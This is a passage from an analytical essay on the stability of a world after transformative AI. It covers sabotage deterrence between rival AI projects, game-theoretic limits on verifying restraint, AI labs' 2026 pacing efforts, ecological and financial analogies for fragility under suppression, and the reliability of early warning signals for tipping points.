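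It may also be hard to tell who sabotaged a project, or whether anyone did. Training a large model often goes wrong for innocent reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides sabotage and so avoids a diplomatic crisis. But a government that blames its own engineers for a failure learns nothing about its rivals' resolve. It might also blame the wrong country. Countries can make the general threat believable by announcing in advance that sabotage will happen, but this doesn't identify the culprit in a particular case. A country could also sabotage a harmless competitor and hope that others would think the failure was an accident.

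The greatest danger is that sabotage leads to war. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are "likely unnecessary", and the measures they recommend would keep most conflicts below that level. But MAIM creates time pressure that a good nuclear balance avoids. When neither side would gain from a first strike, both can wait out a crisis. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may lose its last chance to stop a rival, so it becomes more willing to take risks as the rival's project nears completion. A rival that expects this has a reason to speed up the project or hide it.

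Hiding a project is difficult at present. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else valued by the country building it. This argument depends on advanced AI needing enormous facilities. If better methods meant that the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and spies might never find it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspections would help in such a future, but an inspector can only examine a site that someone has declared or discovered.

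MAIM therefore seems most plausible when dangerous projects are few, large and slow, but a world long after transformative AI might have many small, fast ones. The AI-enforced treaties that MacAskill describes might work better in that world, though hidden projects would be a problem for them too.

### How quickly must someone catch a cheat?

A simple game shows how much a balance between rival powers depends on detecting cheating. In every period, two powers each decide whether to keep an agreement to hold back or secretly break it. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

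If the game continues indefinitely, the threat of losing future cooperation can keep both honest. Let δ be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. If both hold back forever, each gets a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Now suppose one power cheats, the other finds out after n periods, and from then on both cheat forever. The first cheat gets 5 for n periods and 1 afterwards, which adds up to

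[5(1 − δ^n) + δ^n]/(1 − δ) = (5 − 4δ^n)/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^n, which means δ^n ≥ 0.5.

| Periods before detection | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Restraint holds if detecting cheating takes no longer than the delay that would halve a payoff's value to the players. A patient government can tolerate slow inspections, but the discount factor, δ, also includes the chance that the game will continue. If an otherwise perfectly patient government thinks there is a 10% chance each month that the AI race will end for good, δ is 0.9 per month, and inspectors have to catch cheats within about six and a half months.

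Surprise inspections deter cheating slightly better than slow, certain ones. If a cheat has a chance q of being caught at the end of each period, restraint requires a discount factor δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). With q = 0.2, detection takes five periods on average and the required discount factor is 0.83, compared with 0.87 when detection always takes exactly five periods. The requirement is lower because the cheat gives more weight to early losses, so the chance of being caught early outweighs the chance of escaping for a long time.

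All of this assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once it is detected. If five secret periods were enough to gain a permanent lead worth 5 in every later period, cheating would be worth 5/(1 − δ), which is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from not cheating, however patient the players are. Verification would then have to detect cheating before it produced such a lead. Gaining that lead might take years with a nuclear arsenal but only months with AI that speeds up its own development.

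In the game above, a single false alarm ends restraint forever, so the equilibrium is fragile. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 2% of periods, restraint lasts 50 periods on average. The two powers could instead agree to stop holding back for two periods after a reported breach and then start again. If breaches are detected after one period, this deters cheating when δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62, or slightly more once false alarms are possible. The powers would then hold back about 96% of the time. This version has a stabilising feedback because restraint returns after each breakdown. But it requires quick detection, because if a cheat goes unnoticed for five periods, a punishment of five periods or fewer can't cancel the gain.

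### Who held back in 2026?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same idea to AI companies. That July, 1,386 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow down together. Anthropic took a similar position in a blog post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, saying it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers did so too and systems existed to verify it.

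In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

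According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". If a court agreed, each company could lawfully hold back alone, though the game suggests they won't do so for long. A mutual promise to hold back might work, but it would be unlawful. The government could change this. Amodei had asked it for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, and the plaintiffs don't object to such requests. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, so the companies seemed unlikely to get much help soon.

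Anthropic then held back on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he considered the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the abilities of later ones. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley said the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

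These steps probably bought very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei also recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

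Lifland wants development slowed for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

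Anthropic could use a six-week delay to make a model safer even if the rest of the field hardly slowed. The delay also shows that a company will give up some of its lead without a guarantee that others will follow. But it was short enough for Anthropic to absorb, and nothing in the arrangement would punish a competitor that used the time to catch up. Better security could also conflict with MAIM, because security that protects a model from thieves might keep out rival governments too, making the project harder for them to sabotage.

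Countries have made even less progress on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to work out the elements of a possible accord by 2028, but didn't commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while admitting that others might view it less favorably.

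The talks took place under a convention ratified by 128 countries, which make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. This gives a veto to the countries whose restraint matters most. A treaty without them would be easier to write but would leave the largest makers of such weapons free to continue. Even with them, cheating could be hard to catch. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

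## Does suppressing every disturbance make a safe world more fragile?

If decades pass without a serious accident, people can't easily tell whether the danger has gone away or inspectors are still containing it. Foresters and fishery managers know a version of this problem. Some foresters, for example, kept the supply of wood steady for decades while the forest became easier to destroy.

*Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) argued that when managers reduce a system's natural variation, the system loses resilience. *The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) breaks the argument into steps. An agency manages a complicated system for one product, such as timber or fish. It uses machines, chemicals or rules to keep the supply steady, and at first this works. Nobody measures the rest of the system, so species that matter only in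 rare emergencies can disappear without anyone objecting. When trouble comes, businesses that rely on the steady supply demand more control.

Spruce budworm control in eastern Canada is one of the original cases of suppression making a system more fragile. Foresters sprayed the forest with insecticide in the 1950s and 1960s, which kept the trees alive and encouraged companies to build more pulp mills. But the insects survived at moderate levels across a larger and more uniform forest. According to *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996), this left the region open to a worse outbreak than any before it.

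Holling also describes African grasslands where wild herds grazed heavily and then moved on. The heavy grazing favored deep-rooted grasses that survive drought. Ranchers replaced the herds with a steady, moderate number of cattle, and faster-growing, shallow-rooted grasses took over. The land produced more beef in normal years, but a drought could now turn it into shrubland.

Cox thinks the theory is important but says its founders stated it too loosely for anyone to test reliably. Managing for one target can also protect everything the target needs. The US Endangered Species Act partly relies on this, since saving a species often means saving its habitat. Cox adds that every kind of government involves some control, and that handing power to local people or private companies doesn't reliably solve the problem.

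### What happens when crews put out every fire

*Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes in Ponderosa Pine* traces America's policy of aggressive fire suppression to 1910, when a fire burned 1.2 million hectares of Idaho and Montana in two days. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses scars on over 1,200 trees in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico to show how often large fires burned before people kept fire out. Between 1508 and 1899, a large fire typically came every three years, and the longest gap was 12 years. Then livestock ate the grass that carried the flames, Indigenous burning ended, crews put fires out, and the next large fire did not come until 1977.

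The old fires stayed near the ground, removing dead wood and killing small trees, while large trees with thick bark survived. Without these fires, fuel built up until a fire in dry, windy weather could kill whole stands. Since 1995, severe fires have destroyed the forest on about 61,000 hectares, a quarter of the landscape. Wion and colleagues placed patches of this size at random on the historical map, and no arrangement left all the scarred trees alive, so fires like these can't have been normal there in the past 500 years. Seeds from the surviving trees often can't reach the middle of a large burned patch, and shrubs take over, which Wion and colleagues consider a shift to another stable state.

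A simple model shows why stopping most fires can be worse than stopping none. Suppose a fire starts in one year out of three, and a fire that crews fail to stop kills the trees only if at least 15 years have passed since the last such fire. If p is the yearly chance that a fire starts and crews fail to stop it, tree-killing fires occur at a rate of p(1 − p)^15 per year.

| Share of fires stopped | Years between fires | Years between tree-killing fires |
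|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 1,314 |
| 81% | 16 | 42 |
| 95% | 60 | 77 |
| 99% | 300 | 315 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3,015 |

In this imaginary forest, fire crews make the trees safer only if they stop at least about 99.8% of fires, and they do the most harm when they are effective but well short of perfect.

Suppression has a second effect that doesn't depend on fuel. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, point out that crews easily put out mild fires but fail against extreme ones, so the fires that remain are mostly extreme. They simulated thousands of fires, changing only the level of suppression. With the heaviest suppression, the largest 1% of fires caused 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% with no suppression. Average severity rose by as much as it would after about a century of climate change.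 Real fires show a similar pattern. Civil Beat's *Most Wildfires Are Put Out Quickly But That's Causing More Severe Fires* (2024) reports that the 2% of American fires that escape suppression cause about 98% of the burned area in a typical year.

Suppression still reduced the total area burned in the simulations. The pattern also doesn't hold in every forest. Wion and colleagues note that some high-elevation forests have always burned severely and recovered. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (2015) describes increases in severe fire in the southern Rockies but not in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. The warming climate has also made fires worse, so suppression isn't the only cause of the damage in New Mexico.

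### Minsky's account of financial calm

The economist Hyman Minsky described a similar build-up of debt in finance. The safest borrowers can pay the interest and repay the loan out of their income. Riskier ones can pay only the interest, so they have to keep renewing the loan. The riskiest can't even pay the interest unless they borrow more or sell something whose price has risen. In a long calm period, risky loans keep paying off, so lenders make more of them.

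For example, suppose banks require house buyers to put down a deposit as large as the worst fall in prices of the past 20 years. If that fall was 20%, buyers put down 20% of the price. After 20 years in which prices never fell by more than 4%, they put down only 4%. A 10% fall, which the earlier deposits would have covered, now leaves new buyers owing more than their houses are worth. If many of them have to sell, prices fall further.

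The banks looked at the evidence, but the calm had made it misleading. Many economists applied Minsky's account to the crisis of 2008, which followed about two decades of unusually steady growth in rich countries. But we can't tell from one crisis how often calm ends this way. Debt accumulates through people's beliefs about risk, so it is probably a better comparison for a safe world than dead wood.

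### Can steadier conditions shrink the safe range?

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea in models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range. In each model, a manager could smooth out fluctuations over the next few years.

The model lake, based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, reliably stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre flows in each year. The manager of a sewage plant made small changes to its discharge to cancel out recent shocks. This reduced swings in water quality lasting less than about six years but enlarged slower ones. With these changes, the lake began to leave its clear state at a lower average inflow of phosphorus. In the other two models, the fish collapsed at a lower rate of harvest, and woody plants replaced the grass at a lower number of cattle.

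Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place raises the surface somewhere else. In a linear system, where responses are proportional to shocks, this kind of control does not change the average logarithm of the variance across frequencies. Suppose the variance is 1 at every frequency, and a manager halves it across the faster half. Its geometric mean across the slower half must then double, which raises the average variance over all frequencies from 1 to at least 1.25. Slow swings are also more dangerous, because they keep pushing in the same direction before the system can recover.

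Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small family of models, and that no equally complete law exists for nonlinear systems. In the version of the fishery model where the manager smoothed the catch directly, the average catch also rose slightly, and that increase caused part of the damage. Carpenter told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that "when we make complex systems too predictable, we set the stage for collapse", but three models are not enough to support a claim that strong.

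The waterbed effect also applies only to managers who react to shocks after they arrive. Removing the source of the shocks can reduce variance at every frequency. Closing the sewage plant's outlet would do this for the lake, and destroying the last samples of a deadly virus might do it for one kind of pandemic.

### Growth, rigidity, collapse and renewal

Holling's adaptive cycle divides histories like these into four phases. A system grows quickly, then becomes efficient but rigid as it ties up its resources. A shock breaks it apart and releases those resources, and something new grows from them.

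The New Brunswick forest is Holling's best example. Spraying was getting more expensive and the trees were slowly deteriorating, but while spraying seemed to work, agency staff believed they had the budworm under control and plenty of wood to harvest. In the late 1970s, an inventory showed there wouldn't be enough wood for the existing mills, as computer models had predicted. The province passed a new law, and local companies had more freedom to try other methods. The crisis was expensive, but people could recover and learn from it.

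Critics say that the cycle is a metaphor and hard to test. It doesn't specify how long a phase lasts or how to measure rigidity, so people can fit it to almost any history after the fact. For example, a proponent can say that an institution that has lasted 300 years is still in the rigid phase. Holling's own cases also show that a rigid system can change without collapsing, since New Brunswick changed course because of a forecast and a count of its trees.

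### What a long peace could do to a safe world

If a world goes 200 years after transformative AI without a serious accident, its safety budget might be the first thing to shrink. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of disaster next year after n years without one. That is 2% after 48 quiet years and 0.5% after 198, so a government that spent in proportion to the estimate would cut the budget by three-quarters over those 150 years. But the record only shows how dangerous the world is while the safeguards are funded. Nobody has observed such cuts in a safe world after AI, so this is an argument, though the same reasoning misled the banks in the Minsky example.

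Public attention would probably fade as well. New Brunswick's foresters grew complacent, which is evidence that experts can stop looking for a problem they think they have solved, but this is only one case from another field. The evidence that people lose skills they don't practice is more direct. The doctors who found fewer growths without AI had used it for only 12 weeks. Recovering from a disaster takes many skills that nobody would use in a peaceful century, such as running a power grid by hand.

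Diversity might decline simply because one AI monitoring system catches more problems than its rivals every year, so paying for the rivals looks like waste. The grasslands lost their drought-resistant plants in a similar way, but the analogy is limited because governments can decide to fund a backup.

Once a single system remains, it becomes a single point of failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The software was itself a safeguard, and it caused so much damage because so many organisations used it. They recovered within days or weeks, partly because other computers still worked. A world that used one system to monitor every laboratory might have no other working system to help it recover.

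Each of these steps is plausible, but nobody has shown that one leads to the next in a whole civilisation. Commercial flying is a reason for doubt, because airlines became much safer over several decades without regulators losing interest. However, aviation still has enough crashes and near misses each year to keep people's attention, so it is an easier test than a world with no accidents would be.

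### Nobody can afford a small existential catastrophe

A forester can let a small fire burn, but nobody can arrange a small existential catastrophe for practice, because existential catastrophes are permanent by definition. A lesser disaster, such as a pandemic that killed ten million people, might teach governments a great deal, but no decent government would allow one for that reason.

The comparison with fire also fails for a more basic reason: a small fire makes the next one milder by burning the fuel, but a pathogen that leaks from a laboratory doesn't use up the world's dangerous pathogens. Other people may also learn from the leak what is possible. If the forest in the table built up no fuel, stopping 95% of fires would prevent 95% of the damage.

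I think this reply defeats any argument for tolerating dangerous accidents, but the original worry remains. In a quiet world, people grow complacent, lose skills and come to depend on one system. They can reduce all three problems without a real disaster.

One way is to allow failures that people can reverse. Kreider and colleagues simulated an equivalent for forests, "progressive suppression", in which crews let mild fires burn and concentrate on severe ones. The severely burned share of each fire was about 15% to 17% smaller than with no suppression. A government could likewise let companies experiment with AI that schedules deliveries while strictly controlling AI that designs organisms. This approach requires knowing in advance which failures will stay small, and that is hardest with new technology.

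Drills can preserve operators' skills. For one day each year, operators could switch off the main monitoring system and run the backup, keeping the main system ready to switch back on. But a drill mostly prepares people for the failures its designers imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that it is easier to build resilience to known disturbances than to unknown ones.

Diverse safeguards could handle some unknown disturbances. Holling's example is body temperature, which birds and mammals hold close to a lethal level. This seems to break the rule against tight control, but these animals use five mechanisms that work in different ways over overlapping ranges, so the failure of one needn't be fatal. This takes a lot of energy, since warm-blooded animals need about ten times as much for their metabolism as cold-blooded ones. A legislature in a peaceful century might refuse to pay for five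 monitoring systems when one seemed to be enough.

Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, would force people to reconsider old safeguards. They could also remove good ones by accident. If legislators vote every ten years and have a 95% chance of renewing a necessary safeguard each time, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten votes. It would be safer to require a review on the set date but keep the safeguard in force until legislators agree on a replacement. This would encourage less change, though, because the old rule would stay if legislators did nothing.

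### Resilience as a way to win

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND in July 2026, Jackson (2026) argues that governments should treat resilience, including the capacity to recover, as part of their national AI strategy. The title refers to five races between countries: to develop AGI, adopt AI across the economy, dominate the global market, gain military power, and avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents", borrowing a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to respond.

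Countries therefore compete over what remains of AI's benefits after accident costs. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5% lower accident costs. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the winner 90 and the runner-up 85.5, the winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. A runner-up that starts five years late catches up in total gains about 16 years after the winner started.

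Jackson compares AI accidents to fires and looks for firebreaks to stop them spreading. Companies could limit how fast AI agents act, what they can access and how many orders they can place. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls, and data centres could develop ways to shut down one customer's faulty AI without cutting off everyone else. Emergency services could rehearse AI accidents and check whether they have the legal power to disconnect a system. Jackson finds that the American and Chinese strategies include work on AI risk but mostly don't treat managing it as a source of national advantage.

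The paper sets aside the most extreme risks. Jackson doesn't reject prevention but says it isn't enough by itself. The paper's firebreaks are still relevant to a safe world, because moderate accidents could lead to extreme ones, and manual controls would help after many kinds of failure.

Jackson's argument also gives governments a selfish reason to maintain resilience, and this could be one of the safe world's own stabilising feedbacks. But competition would reward resilience less as accidents became rarer, and hardly at all during a long peace. If the winner loses only 2 a year to accidents, a 5% saving is worth 0.1, and the runner-up needs about 4,900 years to make up the same five-year delay.

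### Safe enough to last, free enough to change

The safeguards would then need legal protection, which makes them harder to correct. Suppose a world constitution bans research on making pathogens more dangerous, and only a nine-tenths majority can change it. This stops a reckless government from repealing the ban. But if a new disease appears and the ban blocks the research needed for a vaccine, the same rule lets just over a tenth of the legislature prevent a correction. A lower threshold would make that correction easier, but it would also make a reckless repeal easier.

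The constitution could instead protect the aim of the ban and let inspectors change their methods. They could then learn from drills and small failures, as the ecologists recommend. But a government that wanted to escape the ban could weaken the inspections without changing the ban's wording.

Like a viatopia, this world should make a ban on weapons that could kill everyone very hard to repeal, but let a ruler's emergency powers expire easily. The hardest cases are institutions that seem to need both kinds of rule, such as the worldwide policing that Bostrom considers. Ending it by mistake might let someone build a weapon that kills everyone, but people who keep it by mistake might never be able to remove their rulers.

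## How well do the warning signs of collapse work?

If people could measure how much of a safe world's basin was left, they could repair safeguards before they failed and relax those that were no longer useful. For about twenty years, ecologists have been testing a method that might make this kind of measurement from ordinary records, such as the amount of algae in a lake, without an equation for the system. The method relies on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea to physicists who studied magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

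### How slow recovery shows up in data

Let x be a system's distance from the floor of its valley. If nothing disturbs the system, it returns at a rate k, so a share e^(−kt) of any displacement is left after a time t. This k is the recovery rate in the table for the model lake. Now add random pushes, such as changes in the weather, with σ² as their variance per unit of time, as in Kramers' formula. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use this as their model of a stable system:

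dx = −kx dt + σ dB

where dB is a tiny random push.

Suppose someone measures x at regular intervals of length t. Each measurement equals the last one multiplied by e^(−kt), plus new noise that has nothing to do with the last one. The correlation between successive measurements, called the autocorrelation, is therefore

autocorrelation = e^(−kt)

The variance, V, comes from a balance. In a short time dt, the pull towards the valley floor reduces the variance by 2kV dt, while the random pushes add σ² dt. These cancel out when

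V = σ²/2k

If the recovery rate k falls from 1 to 0.1 and the measurements are one time unit apart, the autocorrelation rises from about 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold. So a system losing its ability to recover should swing more widely, and each measurement should look more like the one before.

The change can be hard to see until late. In the model lake, raising the inflow of phosphorus from 0.03 to 0.05 removes about 62% of the clear state's depth but raises the autocorrelation only from 0.68 to 0.76. With 40 measurements, chance typically moves the estimate by about 0.1, so this rise couldn't be detected with confidence. At an inflow of 0.07, just before the tipping point, the autocorrelation is about 0.9.

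Measuring too rarely can also hide the warning sign. If someone measured the first system only once every 50 time units, the autocorrelation would be almost zero both before and after k fell, because each disturbance would have faded before the next measurement.

Both signs can also appear when k hasn't changed. Stormier weather increases σ² and therefore the variance, and weather that persists for longer raises the autocorrelation. Replacing an old satellite sensor with a more accurate one also raises the autocorrelation, because it removes random error from the data (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024, *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*). The replacement also lowers the variance, so analysts should be suspicious if the two signs move in opposite directions.

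Analysts usually remove any long-term trend, calculate the autocorrelation and variance within a window that slides along the record, and check whether they keep rising. A common measure of this is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and −1 if every later value is lower. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so long trends often arise by chance. In one of Boettiger and Hastings's simulations, the autocorrelation of a stable system rose with a τ of 0.7.

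### Flickering between states

The equations above assume small pushes. If the pushes are large, a system may cross into another basin for a while and then return, which ecologists call flickering. A lake might turn murky for one summer and clear again the next. As the ridge gets closer and lower, these crossings become more frequent, and the variance rises because the record includes values from both states. Even before a crossing, the record may become lopsided, since the pull back is weaker on the side nearest the ridge.

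A system flickers between two states only if noise is strong enough to push it in both directions. In the model lake at an inflow of 0.07, a modest push could make the water turbid, but the turbid state's basin is about 80 times as deep as the clear one, so the lake would probably stay turbid. Flickering also can't warn of a state that is impossible to leave, such as an existential catastrophe. A world could still flicker between less permanent states, such as working and broken arms control.

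### Collapses that give no warning

The theory of slowing down mainly covers one of the four ways out of a basin, the one in which the basin gradually vanishes. A single large shock can throw a system out of a basin that hasn't changed. An unlucky run of small shocks can do the same, and Dakos and colleagues don't expect much warning of it. Even when the basin is vanishing, there may be no usable warning if conditions change too abruptly for a trend to form.

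Some systems fail because conditions change too fast for them to follow, and researchers disagree about whether these failures give early warning. Dakos and colleagues think they could give some, while Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list them among the transitions that may happen without any. In the simple picture of a valley that slides sideways without changing shape, k stays constant, so neither sign would appear.

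Some systems even recover faster as they near collapse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a model in which this happens because slow change narrows the basin without flattening it. Autocorrelation and variance then both fall. Conversely, recovery can slow before a smooth change that people could easily reverse. A rise in autocorrelation and variance is therefore weak evidence of an approaching collapse unless someone already has reason to think that the system has the right kind of tipping point.

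### Damaged drones

The most relevant success of warning signs in an actively maintained state comes from aerospace engineering. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) cut the tips off the propellers of a small four-rotor drone and had it fly by itself. It hovered, flew in circles and moved between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. With 30% of a propeller blade missing, it consistently lost control and shot upwards. With 15% missing, it occasionally did so in demanding conditions.

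The team recorded 247 drone flights of about a minute each, with no damage, 10% damage or 15% damage, and calculated the autocorrelation of each rotor's speed. They report a "probability of superiority", which is the chance that a random reading from a damaged drone is higher than a random reading from an undamaged one. A useless sign would score 0.5. Autocorrelation scored 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%.

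The result at 10% damage is real but small. If the readings followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that went off for 5% of undamaged readings would catch only about 9% of readings at 10% damage and 26% at 15%. A practical monitor could do better by combining many readings. It could also do better by checking each rotor separately, because most of the increase came from the damaged rotor.

The drone has a controller, a program that compares the drone's movement with its intended movement and adjusts the rotors up to a thousand times a second. Because a good controller hides damage, the drone at 10% damage followed almost the same path as an undamaged one, and someone watching only its path would have noticed nothing. But the rotor speeds, which reflect how the controller and the drone affect each other, had already changed. Van Beers and colleagues found a similar pattern in 120 flights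 of a second drone, which had a human pilot and could still hover with 55% of a blade missing.

They also point out that higher autocorrelation doesn't show how far away the threshold is or what is causing the trouble, so it gives little guidance on how to fix it. It is only meaningful when compared with the drone's normal behaviour. If the drone was already close to instability when someone recorded that behaviour, it could lose control before the reading visibly changed. People also have to know which variable to measure.

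The experiment made a controlled comparison of damaged and undamaged drones, which much of the research on warning signs lacks. It didn't test whether rising autocorrelation predicts a particular crash, because all 247 flights ended safely and the team did the calculations afterwards.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Many studies look at the years before a historical collapse and report that the warning signs were rising. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show why this can mislead. They name the mistake after an error made in criminal trials. In 1968, California's Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested partly on a mathematician's estimate that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts had treated this as the chance that the accused was innocent. But a few innocent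 people among millions may match by coincidence, and the police had looked for someone who matched.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept its conditions constant, so there was no approaching tipping point for warning signs to detect. Some populations still eventually collapsed because of an unlucky run of births and deaths. They examined 266 of these populations and found that variance and autocorrelation were much more likely to rise before the collapse than in the simulations as a whole.

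This happens because the pull back towards the valley floor is strong, so a population can reach the ridge by chance only if it takes many steps in the same direction in quick succession. Such a run produces high autocorrelation and high variance in the data. Studying only collapsed systems selects for these runs.

Although all 266 populations collapsed, anyone who predicted a collapse on seeing the same rise as it happened would usually have been wrong, because most populations that drift towards the ridge turn back. Historical studies leave those populations out. Experiments with many copies of the same system avoid this problem because researchers count every copy, whether or not it collapses.

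### How many false alarms?

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection*, Boettiger and Hastings estimate how often the signs would fail even under favourable conditions. They used records of a simulated population that they pushed towards collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas, and the start of a past glaciation, as shown by the chemistry of Antarctic ice. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and counted how often rising variance distinguished the two kinds. They also tested a more demanding method, which measures how much better the tipping-point model fits a record than the stable model does.

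| Record | Measurements | Caught by variance | Caught by model fitting | False alarms with variance | False alarms with model fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The two "caught" columns show the share of approaching collapses that each method detects when it is allowed false alarms for 5% of stable systems. The two "false alarms" columns show the share of stable systems that trigger an alarm when the method must detect 90% of collapses.

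For the water fleas and the glaciation, rising variance detected about 5% of collapses at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. Model fitting did much better, especially with 121 measurements. But the artificial records came from the same models that the method was used to distinguish, so the perfect score for the glaciation shows what is possible when the theory is exactly right. Collapses in real systems would presumably be harder to detect.

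### Nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, ran the kind of test needed to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, using both lakes that had tipped and lakes that hadn't. They collected long records of plankton from nine lakes in several countries and looked at plant-like and animal plankton separately in each lake, which gave 18 cases. They counted a change as a tipping point of the right kind only if the data showed a sudden jump over time, a jump in response to a small change in conditions, two separate clusters of values, and some sign of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 cases met this standard.

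This gave them 44 records that led up to a tipping point and 242 that didn't. The best approach combined many species and added new data as it arrived. It classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones correctly, but the uncertainty range for both figures included 50%. The classic method, a sliding window applied to one species at a time, was right for only 29% of yearly records.

A machine-learning program called EWSNet detected 92% of the approaching tipping points in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms for 80% of the records with no tipping point. A version trained on rescaled data detected only 12% of the tipping points and raised false alarms for 23% of the records without one. The program's results therefore depended heavily on how the data were prepared.

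O'Brien and colleagues gave the methods an advantage by choosing, for each one, the way of removing trends and seasons that detected the most tipping points. Their test may still be unfair because it assumed that every kind of plankton should show the signs, whereas in theory some species reveal a lake's slowing down much more than others do. But a lake manager who doesn't know which species to watch would face the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues also call their classification of the lakes a best guess. They suggest that ecologists should rely less on the idea of tipping points and measure stability in ways that don't assume one exists. That suggestion fits the evidence from Davidson and colleagues that many lakes respond to nutrients gradually.

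### Ten beehives

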